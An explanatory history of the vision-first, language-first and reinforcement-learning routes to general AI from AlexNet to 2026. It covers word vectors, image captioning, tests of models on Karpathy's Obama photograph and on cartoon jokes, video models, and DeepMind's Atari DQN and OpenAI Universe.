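# Vision-first and language-first routes to general AI, from 2012 to 2026

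## What AI could and could not do after AlexNet

Vision-first and language-first are two views about what a machine should learn first to become generally intelligent. General AI, or AGI, means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions vary. The vision-first view is that a machine should learn the structure of the world from images, video or movement before it learns language. The language-first view is that language is the best starting point, either as training material or as the means of teaching. A third route starts with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game. The London company DeepMind took this route in 2013 with Atari video games.

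The vision-first and language-first routes were tendencies rather than organised camps, and the labels mostly came later. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the 2012 AlexNet paper, which changed computer vision, and a 2013 paper on learning about words from raw text. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, had their best-known successes with images. But Manning (2015) reports in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* that LeCun called language understanding the next big step, and that Hinton expected the most exciting work of the next five years to be on text and video together.

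The argument over vision-first and language-first routes to general AI took its modern form after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a contest in recognising objects in photographs.

### How AlexNet learned to name objects

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The network learns these weights, which start out random. Training means giving the network an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation, an algorithm several groups developed in the 1980s, calculates those directions. Nobody writes a rule for what a dog looks like. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015),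 the first layers of the Toronto network came to respond to edges and corners, and later layers to shapes and eventually to dogs or people.

Neural networks were an old method by 2012, and most vision researchers distrusted them. They designed the features a program should look for by hand, and used machine learning only to sort images by those features. Neural networks had lacked a large supply of labelled pictures and enough computing power to use them.

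The pictures came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began assembling in the 2000s. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset of the time covered just twenty kinds of object. Li's team gathered some fifteen million images from the internet and sorted them into 21,841 categories. Between 2007 and 2009 it hired about 50,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images and check the labels. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, so the most influential test in machine vision was always a test of attaching English nouns to pictures. This is one reason to be careful with the idea that vision and language were ever fully separate routes.

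From 2010 the team ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training images. Each image had only one label, even if it showed several objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that might also contain an apple. The image doesn't show which of the two the labeller chose, so the organisers allowed each program five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

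The best top-5 error was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, by the count that ImageNet published with the 2012 results. Then Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, whose system relied on hand-designed features. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained first on the larger ImageNet collection. Five networks without the extra data reached 16.4%, and a single one 18.2%, so even one network on its own would have won by eight points. (Li and Krishna describe AlexNet's accuracy as 41 percent higher than the runner-up's. That figure fits the relative fall in errors; accuracy itself rose from about 74% to about 85%.)

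AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five were convolutional, which means they applied the same small filters to every part of the picture, so an edge detector learned in one corner worked everywhere. A network with so many weights can memorise its training pictures instead of learning general patterns. To counter this, Krizhevsky and his colleagues in Toronto trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each image and switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step, a technique called dropout. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Based on their experiments, they thought faster cards and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

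Other groups soon confirmed this, though they added ideas of their own. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that the winning error fell to 11.7% that year and 6.7% in 2014.

However, naming objects is only a small part of seeing. In *Science*, Bohannon (2014) described a video of PR2, a humanoid robot, making a sandwich. It dropped the bread on the toaster and held up a slice of salami for what seemed a very long time, even though the kitchen had only one plate and one knife. Deep learning could help such a robot identify the bread, but not work out where the bread was in relation to its moving hand, where a falling slice would land, or why an unplugged toaster makes no toast. Tomaso Poggio, who studies human and machine vision at MIT, added that a child needs only a couple of examples of a new object, while a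 network needed huge numbers. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had made a similar complaint in a 2012 blog post about a funny photograph. The Toronto group hoped to move on to video, because the order of events carries information that still images lack.

### Language processing in 2012 and 2013

Language processing had no breakthrough comparable to AlexNet. Many language programs represented each word as its number in a vocabulary list, so "big" was no more similar to "large" than to "Tuesday". The n-gram model, a standard tool, estimated the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occurred. Search engines, spam filters and virtual assistants often ignored word order and matched keywords. According to MIT Technology Review, Apple's assistant Siri fitted whatever the user said into a small number of categories with scripted responses.

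The most impressive language system of the period was IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* on 14 January 2011 (Ferrucci, 2013). Contestants on the quiz must name what a clue describes. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a manoeuvre, invented in the 1500s to speed up a game, that involves two pieces of the same colour. The answer is castling. Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and picked out the word that fixes the type of answer, here "manoeuvre". It then searched a stored library of encyclopaedias, dictionaries and news articles, and drew up several hundred candidate answers. Separate programs scored the evidence for the candidates, and a learned formula combined their scores into one confidence figure, which determined whether Watson would press the buzzer.

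About 20 researchers worked on Watson for three years, and the system used more than 100 different techniques. This effort was necessary because IBM's existing question-answering program got only 13% of the clues right after four weeks of adapting it to the quiz. Human winners typically got between 85% and 95% of the clues they chose to answer. Watson used machine learning, but people had designed most of its parts for particular jobs, much as vision researchers had designed features before 2012. LeCun thought Watson was "cute as a demonstration" and unlikely to carry over to anything else. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, so Watson never had to connect a word to anything visible.

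A different approach appeared in January 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, presented the method that became known as word2vec. It represents each word as a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and it learns the numbers from ordinary text. In the version called skip-gram, the program takes one word at a time and tries to predict the words around it. For a word with vector *v* and a possible neighbour with vector *u*, the predicted probability is

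p(neighbour | word) = exp(u · v) / Σ exp(u′ · v)

where u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and the sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that really do occur nearby get high probabilities. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors.

In a toy example, each vector has two numbers, the first high for royalty and the second high for women. "King" might be (9, 1), "man" (1, 1) and "woman" (1, 9). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (9, 9), about where "queen" should be. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning. The same arithmetic often works on them, even though nobody had programmed in any facts about kings or queens.

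The famous "king" example, which Mikolov and colleagues credit to earlier work, can mislead. Their search for the nearest word leaves out the words in the question, so "king" could never come back as the answer. When they compared several methods on thousands of such puzzles, skip-gram got 55% of those about meaning right and 59% of those about grammar, with synonyms counted as mistakes. That October, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) named two deeper limits. The vectors ignore word order, and they cannot build the meaning of an idiomatic phrase. For example, the meanings of "air" and "Canada" don't combine to mean the airline Air Canada. The paper treated common phrases as single words, which helps with names like this but not with sentences.

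According to Manning, deep learning's main contribution to language research by 2015 was still word vectors. Deep learning had suddenly cut errors in speech and object recognition by 25% or 50%, but had not done the same for higher-level language problems. Manning thought this difference could easily persist.

### Older ideas behind the routes

The disagreement about where to start is older than these systems. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested two places for machines to start. One was a very abstract activity, such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and then teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and wanted to try both. Neither suggestion is purely vision-first or language-first, but both later traditions could claim the second, because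 the machine begins with senses and is taught through language.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but robots still struggled to make a sandwich in 2014. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in the 1980s. He observed that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests while lacking the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to people because they are not very good at it. Supporters of vision-first research take the paradox as a reason to work on perception and movement early, since most of the difficulty lies there. That argument works only if other skills build on perception and movement, which their difficulty alone does not show.

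The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad supplied an argument for the missing premise in 1990, with the symbol grounding problem. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every definition would lead to more symbols and never to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad concluded that at least some words need grounding, a connection to the things, perceptions or actions they refer to, and that other words could then get their meaning from combinations of grounded ones. The problem applies to word2vec, whose vector for "strawberry" depends entirely on other words. AlexNet connected the word to the look of the fruit, and Harnad had proposed neural networks as a way to learn such connections. But AlexNet learned nothing else about strawberries, such as their taste, their season or the fact that people eat them. Language-first researchers have to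 show either that a machine can get most of what it needs from the way words are used, or that the grounding can come later.

### Why the order mattered in practice

Several laboratories worked on vision and language at once, but data, people and computing time were limited, and the choice of which problem to tackle first shaped later work. Researchers also used ImageNet to train networks for other visual tasks, until almost every method in computer vision started from a model trained on it, "for better or for worse", as Li and Krishna note. A shared benchmark defines progress for a whole field, and ImageNet measured how well models named objects, not how well they predicted physical events such as where a falling object would land.

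After AlexNet's success, Google bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had founded, and Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. According to Bohannon, billions of dollars had gone into deep learning by October 2014. The investment extended beyond vision, and many of LeCun's researchers at Facebook were soon working on language.

Text was also much cheaper to train on than labelled images. ImageNet had needed tens of thousands of paid workers, but Word2vec needed none, because the neighbouring words in a text serve as the right answers. This is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data without human labels. A larger training set therefore cost little more than the computing time, and it improved results. On a test of analogies between phrases, Mikolov and colleagues reached 66% accuracy with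 6 billion words of text and 72% with about 33 billion. Few people drew a large conclusion from this improvement. As late as 2015, the psychologist Gary Marcus told MIT Technology Review that deep learning depended on large amounts of carefully annotated data, and that there might never be enough of it for language.

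## A photograph and a video: two tests set in 2012 and 2014

On 9 August 2010 the White House photographer Pete Souza took a picture in a locker room at the University of Texas in Austin. Marvin Nicholson, who ran President Obama's trips, is weighing himself. Obama stands behind him with a toe on the scale, and other people are laughing. The names and the place come from the photograph's caption, as reprinted in *Revisiting Karpathy's “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024).

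In October 2012, Andrej Karpathy used this picture as a test for AI. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), he asked what a computer would have to know to understand it as a person does, and listed ten things a viewer works out at a glance.

About half of them concern the room. There are people in what Karpathy took to be a hallway, and some of them are reflections in three mirrors. One man is Obama, whose face fills only a few pixels, but the suits around him help identify him. The scale is a white patch that blends into the background, and a viewer finds it mostly from Nicholson's pose and from knowing how people use scales. Obama's foot rests slightly on top of the scale. Distances measured on the flat picture would not establish this, because it depends on where the objects are in three dimensions.

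The rest concern physics and minds. A scale measures force, so Obama's toe pressing on it makes the reading too high. Nicholson cannot see Obama's foot and probably cannot feel the push. People are often self-conscious about their weight, and in a few seconds Nicholson will read a number that confuses him. The people in the background are amused because they expect his confusion, so the viewer has to reason about what they think he is about to think. The scene is funnier because presidents don't usually play pranks like this.

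Many of these steps depend on earlier ones. A program that missed the toe would see a man weighing himself and no joke. But a viewer can get some steps wrong and still understand the joke, as Karpathy did when he took the scene for a hallway; according to the caption, it is a locker room. The photograph is therefore a good illustration but awkward to use as a test, because nobody has fixed which of the ten answers a machine must get right to pass.

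The tests of the day required much less. ImageNet required labels, and Pascal VOC, another contest, added only boxes around the objects. Karpathy knew of research on poses and actions but thought it disconnected and only half working. He doubted his colleagues' argument that lots more images and video, maybe some text, and a better learning algorithm would be enough. He thought crucial pieces were missing, and that finding the right data in the right form, such as data on how a scale works, would be as hard as drawing the inferences.

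He answered that machines may need embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body through which they sense and act. They would need something like a person's years of continuous experience, the ability to interact with the world, and a way of choosing what to learn from, which he could "barely even imagine". He called this conclusion "seemingly inescapable", but it doesn't quite follow from his list, which describes what a viewer knows, not how the viewer must have learned it. Most people first learn about scales by standing on them, but one can also read that a scale measures force. In 2012 no program could learn much physics or psychology by reading, so this alternative was easy to overlook.

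### Hinton's forecasts about video and jokes

Karpathy gave no date, but Geoffrey Hinton did when he answered readers' questions on Reddit two years later. According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), he said he would be disappointed if in five years nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates the session to November 2014, so the deadline was November 2019. Hinton gave no probability and didn't say how long the video or how good the story should be.

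Hinton also suggested replacing the Turing test with questions about pictures. In the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. Programs such as Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could fool people without understanding anything, because people read meaning into the replies. With a picture, the judge can check the replies against something outside the conversation.

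Hinton was more cautious about humour. In Robinson's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for the University of Toronto's news service, he said it might be "a very long time" before computers could understand poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. The interview mentions his place on the 2016 Wired 100 list, and a blog had copied its opening by 8 December that year, so it dates from late 2016. He therefore expected computers to pass the video test fairly soon but to take much longer to understand the joke in the photograph.

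### Captions, 2014 to 2016

Hinton gave his Reddit answers just as the first convincing programs for describing photographs appeared. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI*, a sceptical survey from early 2015, lists groups at Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto that published captioning papers at almost the same time, around the end of 2014. Karpathy was one of the Stanford researchers. According to his Stanford page, he worked with Fei-Fei Li during his doctorate on networks for vision, language and the two together.

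The common design had two parts. The first, the image encoder, was a convolutional network like AlexNet. Researchers typically trained it to name objects, then removed the final naming step and kept the list of numbers from the layer before, which summarises what is in the picture. The second part, the text generator, was a recurrent network. Such a network produces a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary of the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is a product:

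p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | word 1, image) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, image) × …

Training adjusted the program's weights to make the captions people had written for a set of photographs more probable. To describe a new photograph, the program chose a likely first word, fed that word back in to choose the next, and repeated this until it produced an end marker.

The generator always writes something like a caption, even when the encoder gives it little information. FastML noticed that every caption on the front page of Stanford's demonstration was correct, but a large share of those in the wider collection were wrong. Toronto's program gave five captions for each picture, and those for one photograph of a boy and a baby included "a young boy has a baby in his mouth". FastML concluded that the method did not understand numbers or colours. When Microsoft put a captioning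 program called CaptionBot online in 2016, users quickly found worse mistakes. Digital Trends' *Captionbot is another AI from Microsoft* reports that the program mistook Michelle Obama for a mobile phone.

Better captioning alone would not have been enough to pass Karpathy's test. The people who wrote the training captions described what was visible, and had no reason to explain what a scale measures or what a man standing on it doesn't know. *We Are Humor Beings* (2015) did address humour directly. It studied what makes a scene funny to people, and tried to predict how funny a scene was, which objects made it funny, and how to make it more or less so. A program like this can learn that an object is out of place without being able to explain why people laugh.

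### Two models meet the photograph

In April 2022 DeepMind announced Flamingo, a vision-language model that takes text mixed with images or video and answers in text. DeepMind built it by connecting a trained image network to a large language model, which had learned mainly by predicting the next word in text. DeepMind (2022) presented it as a model that could pick up a new task from a handful of examples and then answer questions about a new image or video.

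Members of the team shared dialogues with Flamingo on Twitter, including one about Karpathy's photograph, offered as an answer to the challenge from ten years earlier. A reader's summary of the system, *Flamingo* (2022), lists this exchange as the "obama dialog". The following spring, Azerbayev's Yale lecture *Flamingo* (2023) introduced the system with Karpathy's list and returned to it at the end. However, a dialogue is a weaker demonstration than an unprompted explanation, because the person asking directs the model to particular details, and a question about Obama's foot reveals much of the joke.

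In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could also take images as input. Karpathy, who had just rejoined the company, wrote on Twitter that they had tried the photograph and that GPT-4 had solved it, which he had found hard to believe. He cautioned that his own post, or something derived from it, might have been in the training data.

By 2025, recognizing Obama, one of the ten steps, partly depended on company policy. A tester gave six current models a portrait of him and asked who it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him. GPT-4.1 declined to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in a library or bookstore.

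### Whether the models already knew the answer

Karpathy's worry is serious. The photograph's public caption describes Obama jokingly putting his toe on the scale, so it identifies the prank, the foot and the scale, which covers very few pixels. The 2012 post spells out all ten inferences in plain English. A model that recognised the picture could repeat that explanation with little analysis of the image.

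An earlier version of the *Flamingo* paper describes a training set of text and images from about 43 million web pages. *Flamingo* (2022) reports a search of the 185 million images on those pages for pictures from six standard tests. The search found 1,314 possible duplicates, 125 of them exact, which is far too few to explain good scores. Karpathy's photograph belongs to none of those tests, so the search did not cover it. It is also the kind of picture that many pages reproduce with an explanation next to it.

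New pictures are a fairer test. In 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong tried a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, similar to Flamingo, partly on images that another AI had just generated. *Assessing AlephAlphas Multimodal Model* describes the trial as thoroughly unscientific, but the answers are informative. The model recognised that seven hedgehogs were playing musical chairs. When shown a sailing ship inside a light bulb, it said the ship was the size of a light bulb.

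The model did worse when the point of a picture was that something was wrong. One image showed pigs with an accidental pair of wings. When asked what was weird about it, the model answered "The pigs", and when asked what was weird about the pigs, it answered that they were not real. It mentioned the wings only when the tester asked how the left pig differed from a real one. When shown a clock face without hands, it insisted there were two. These failures matter for the photograph because its point is that one foot is in the wrong place. They also support Hinton's preference for questions about pictures, since "two" would have been a sensible answer in a typed conversation about how many hands a clock has. The tester also foresaw the trouble with famous pictures. The model had identified a well-known photograph of Muhammad Ali in the ring, though it named the wrong opponent, and the tester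 expected later models to recognise all such pictures.

### Explaining jokes

The most thorough test of humour uses *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers send in captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the contest into three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, telling a winning caption from a weaker one, and explaining why a winner is funny. The best models that worked from the drawing itself scored 30 percentage points below people at matching.

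In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 based its explanations on a written description of each cartoon, so it didn't have to see anything. People still preferred a human explanation more than two thirds of the time. All three judges preferred GPT-4's in only 8 of 130 cases, and the researchers thought some of those verdicts were mistaken. One of the eight was for a cartoon in which two teachers walk down a school corridor while children walk on the walls and ceiling, and a teacher remarks that kids used to have some respect for the law of gravity. GPT-4's explanation began well but then lapsed into non sequiturs, which the judges had perhaps skimmed over. Jack Hessel, who led the work, pointed out in Progressive Charlestown's *AI models don't get the joke* (2023) that even if a machine outscored humans, people would still ask whether it truly understood.

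A written description removes more of the problem than it seems to, because its writer has already noticed what is odd. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) still uses written descriptions for the cartoon task. In its example, a cloud in joke-shop glasses hands a man on Mount Sinai a tablet, with the caption "Remember, it's all in the timing." The model receives the place, the names of Moses and God, and a separate line stating that the odd thing is the cloud's disguise. For Karpathy's photograph, the equivalent would be a note reading "a man is secretly pressing on the scale".

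Models that had to find the relevant details in an image themselves had mixed results in 2023. *TouchStone* (2023), a test for vision-language models, includes the question of why a photograph is funny. The photograph shows a cat in a fighting stance, with a line from the song "Kung Fu Fighting" printed on it. Qwen-VL connected the pose to the song. LLaVA gave a long explanation that cats don't usually box but didn't mention the lyric. InstructBLIP answered only that the cat was doing a kung fu move.

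Models still had difficulty in 2026, at least with jokes from outside the English-speaking world. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) collects memes in Bangla, where the humour often depends on a figurative link between picture and text. One of them uses a picture of Obama putting a medal on himself. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and the smaller model Phi-4 both recognised Obama, which Karpathy had counted as an achievement, but neither explained the joke correctly. GPT-5.2 identified the theme of self-praise but linked it to a muddled remark about eating a breakfast one has brought home oneself. Phi-4 described the joke as being about a guest who rejects somebody.

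In a 2023 conversation with Fei-Fei Li, reported in Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, Hinton said that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that this had convinced him machines would overtake people. Google had published PaLM in April 2022, less than six years after his 2016 remark in Toronto. But that remark was about understanding jokes "as well as people", and the cartoon results show that GPT-4, a later model, still fell short of that. If "a very long time" meant decades, he was too pessimistic about AI explaining jokes at all, and also too pessimistic, though less so, about it understanding them as well as people do. He said in the same conversation that AI was still terrible at telling jokes.

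### Video after the 2019 deadline

In November 2019, no system could watch an arbitrary YouTube video and tell its story, though systems could describe short clips. VATEX, a dataset released that year to test video description, consists of clips of about ten seconds with one-sentence captions. A good caption for such a clip might be "A man is slicing an onion." Telling a story also requires explaining who wanted what and why one event led to another.

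Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, described the field similarly half a year after the deadline. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that current methods worked better at the lower and middle levels of vision than at the higher, "cognitive" ones. His Tesla, for example, had reacted wrongly to a skateboarder, whose next move is hard to predict from watching only pedestrians. He also warned of what he called the fallacy of the successful first step. In many vision problems, half of a solution takes a minute, 90% takes a day and 99% may take five years. Hinton made his five-year forecast in the same month as a very successful first step in captioning.

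Even Flamingo processed only a small number of frames from a video. In training it received eight frames, one for each second. In use it received thirty frames at three per second, which covered about ten seconds. Nine of its tests used video, and most of those required a category or a short answer.

The first widely noticed system to do roughly what Hinton had described was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, which could take in about an hour of video. Google demonstrated it on a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton and reported that it could analyse the plot and pick out small details. By that measure, the system arrived a little over four years after Hinton's deadline. Karpathy's worry applies here too, since plot summaries of Keaton's films are easy to find online. But a silent film has no spoken dialogue, so the model could not have got the story from a transcript.

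Scores have risen since. Video-MME consists of multiple-choice questions about 900 YouTube videos that last from eleven seconds to an hour. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 75% of them right in 2024, and Google reported 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. On Video-MMMU, which tests what a model can learn from recorded lectures, Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Guessing would give 25% on Video-MME, so these are strong results. But picking one of four answers is easier than telling a story, and much of a lecture's content is in words.

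In 2014, Gary Marcus proposed a stricter test, in which a program would have to watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. A discussion on Astral Codex Ten quotes the proposal, which Marcus later considered still unsolved. His test was stricter mainly because the program had to handle any video. Hinton asked only for something that could watch a video and tell what happened, which existed by 2024.

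### How Karpathy's claims held up

Karpathy was right that the photograph was difficult. The captioning programs of 2014 and 2015 could not have explained it, and almost ten years passed after his post before anyone showed a model that seemed to. That was longer than Hinton allowed for video, but much shorter than Karpathy's phrase "really, really far away" suggests.

Karpathy's record on the missing ingredients is mixed. He doubted that more data and a cleverer learning algorithm would be enough, but they broadly were, although the network designs also changed. In the talk *Scholars & Big Models*, Barron (2023), a vision researcher at Google, called language models extremely strong evidence that scale works and described the recognition of what pictures contain as "not done, but we're close". Karpathy was right that the form of the data would matter as much as the method. He had mentioned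 text only with a "maybe", but it turned out to contain much of what his list required, including how weighing scales work and how people feel about their weight.

Flamingo's proportions fit this reading. Its language model had 70 billion weights and its image network 435 million, about 160 times fewer, with roughly 10 billion more in the layers that connected them. The number of weights doesn't measure knowledge, and Azerbayev asked the Yale students whether such a small visual part limits the system or vision simply needs fewer weights. Some evidence points to a limit. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision’s Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) found GPT-4's image input particularly sensitive to the wording of the request, to misleading text inside the picture and to the relative positions of things, which a system must judge to tell whether a toe is on a scale or next to it.

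Karpathy's claim about the body has fared worst. Neither Flamingo nor GPT-4 had a body or had ever stood on a scale. If GPT-4 did more than recall the 2012 post, a machine doesn't need a body to explain this photograph. If it only recalled the post, its answer proves nothing either way, and the evidence against Karpathy comes from the new pictures and jokes, on which models without bodies did moderately well and then better. Neither result settles what a machine needs to act in such a room. In a 2020 interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, Hinton said it was unclear how much the language model GPT-3 understood of the text it wrote. But if a robot opens a drawer, takes out a block and reports having done so, he thought it hard to deny that it understands what it is doing.

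In 2012 Karpathy thought a machine would have to live through something like a human childhood to get better representations of things in the world, but his view has changed. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) summarises an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI should not learn as animals do, quickly and from raw experience. Karpathy answered that animals may be a poor model. A zebra walks soon after birth, so it cannot have learned to by trial and error; evolution has somehow stored the skill in its DNA. AI systems got their big improvement from pretraining, the long first phase of learning from general data, which gave them those better representations.

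## Learning from pixels and rewards: Atari and OpenAI Universe

In 2025, Karpathy argued against copying the way animals learn, with a failed attempt of his own in mind. At OpenAI in 2016, he had worked on agents (programs that choose actions) that he hoped would learn to use web pages through a screen, keyboard and mouse. The project followed the reinforcement learning route, in which a general agent would start with only raw screen images and a score. Like the vision-first view, this route put seeing before language, but an agent learned to see only what helped it earn rewards.

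The route's first major success came from DeepMind. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The program received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick moves. It had no information about which shape on the screen it controlled or what the aim was.

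### How the Atari system worked

The program first turned each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels grey, shrank it and cut out a square of 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. It then stacked the last four squares into one input, because a single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

The network was similar to AlexNet but smaller. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, then a layer of 256 units, and one output for each of the 4 to 18 moves a game allowed. Each output estimated the points still to come if the program made that move now and played as well as possible afterwards. Researchers call this estimate a Q-value, and DeepMind named the system a deep Q-network, or DQN. Most of the time, it made the move with the highest Q-value.

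To learn the Q-values, the program compared each estimate with a slightly better informed one from a step later:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the new screen input, and the maximum runs over all moves a′ available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the old estimate Q(s, a).

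Suppose the game is Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball hits a brick, and the reward is 1. On the new screen, the best move has an estimate of 3.0. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the old estimate was 1.7 too low. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it would raise this entry by a tenth of the error, to 2.17. DQN instead adjusted the network's weights to move the output towards 3.7, which also changed the estimates for similar screens. This mattered because the program would rarely meet exactly the same screen twice.

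The target is partly a guess, but each step adds some real information about the score. Over many games, the estimates come to reflect a reward first at the moment just before it, then at the earlier moves that led there. In the game Seaquest, the estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as a torpedo was about to hit it, and fell once the enemy was gone.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the program's current behaviour determines which examples it learns from next. A program that favours moving left, for example, soon has examples only from the left side of the screen. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, an idea from the early 1990s. The program stored its last million steps and trained on random batches of 32, which mixed old and new situations.

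The agent also had to try moves it did not yet rate highly. At first it chose every move at random, and over the first million frames the random share fell to 10%. Training lasted 10 million frames, at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed.

### Results on the seven games

The table gives average scores, except for the human figure, which is an expert's median score after about two hours with each game. The earlier programs also learned from rewards, but they used features that people had designed. Some received each of the console's 128 colours separately, which comes close to labelling the objects, because each type of object has its own colour in many games.

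| Game | Random moves | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat a human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but scored a tenth of the expert's points or less at Q\*bert and Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues explained that these two games, like Space Invaders, require a strategy over a long stretch of play.

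The result looked like a path to general AI mainly because DeepMind had used the same network design and learning algorithm for every game. The only setting DeepMind changed was how often the program sampled the screen in Space Invaders, because it would otherwise have missed the blinking lasers. The games supplied the rewards, so nobody had to label data. A 2015 version beat human-level scores on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

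The learning method was general, but each game had its own network, trained from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

### OpenAI's goals and Universe

Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk set out OpenAI's plans in June 2016, six months after it was founded. OpenAI's technical goals (2016) included a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games, a goal the four said was inspired by DeepMind's work. The other goals were a robot for basic housework, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language, and a measure of progress across all these kinds of task. Language was therefore one project among several rather than the foundation for the rest.

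In December came a much larger playground. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) let an agent operate almost any program through a remote desktop, where it received the pixels and sent back key presses and mouse movements. The release included Atari games, a thousand browser games, of which a hundred had rewards, and 80 small web tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In one more realistic task, the agent got the details of a flight and had to search for it on a booking site. (Facebook researchers had proposed a training environment made of text the year before.)

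OpenAI wanted one agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". It hoped Universe would do for such agents what ImageNet had done for vision. It acknowledged that agents of the time began from nothing, would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", and carried nothing over to the next task. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, told Scientific American (2016) that a system trained to find its way through a maze was completely lost if someone changed the maze's colour.

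In early tests, an agent trained for an hour scored +17 at a very fast version of Pong, compared with −11 for people. Scores could range from −21 to 21. Training also worked on several racing games. On some of the web tasks, however, reinforcement learning got stuck, and OpenAI solved them by first training the agent to copy recordings of people. By 2018 OpenAI had abandoned Universe for a library of old console games.

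### Why progress stalled

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already earned a reward. Random moves sometimes win a point in Pong, but in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player scores nothing until they have climbed ladders, avoided a moving skull and collected a key. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, improved results on this game by starting the program from checkpoints that human players had reached. This worked around the exploration problem because people had already found the way to those checkpoints.

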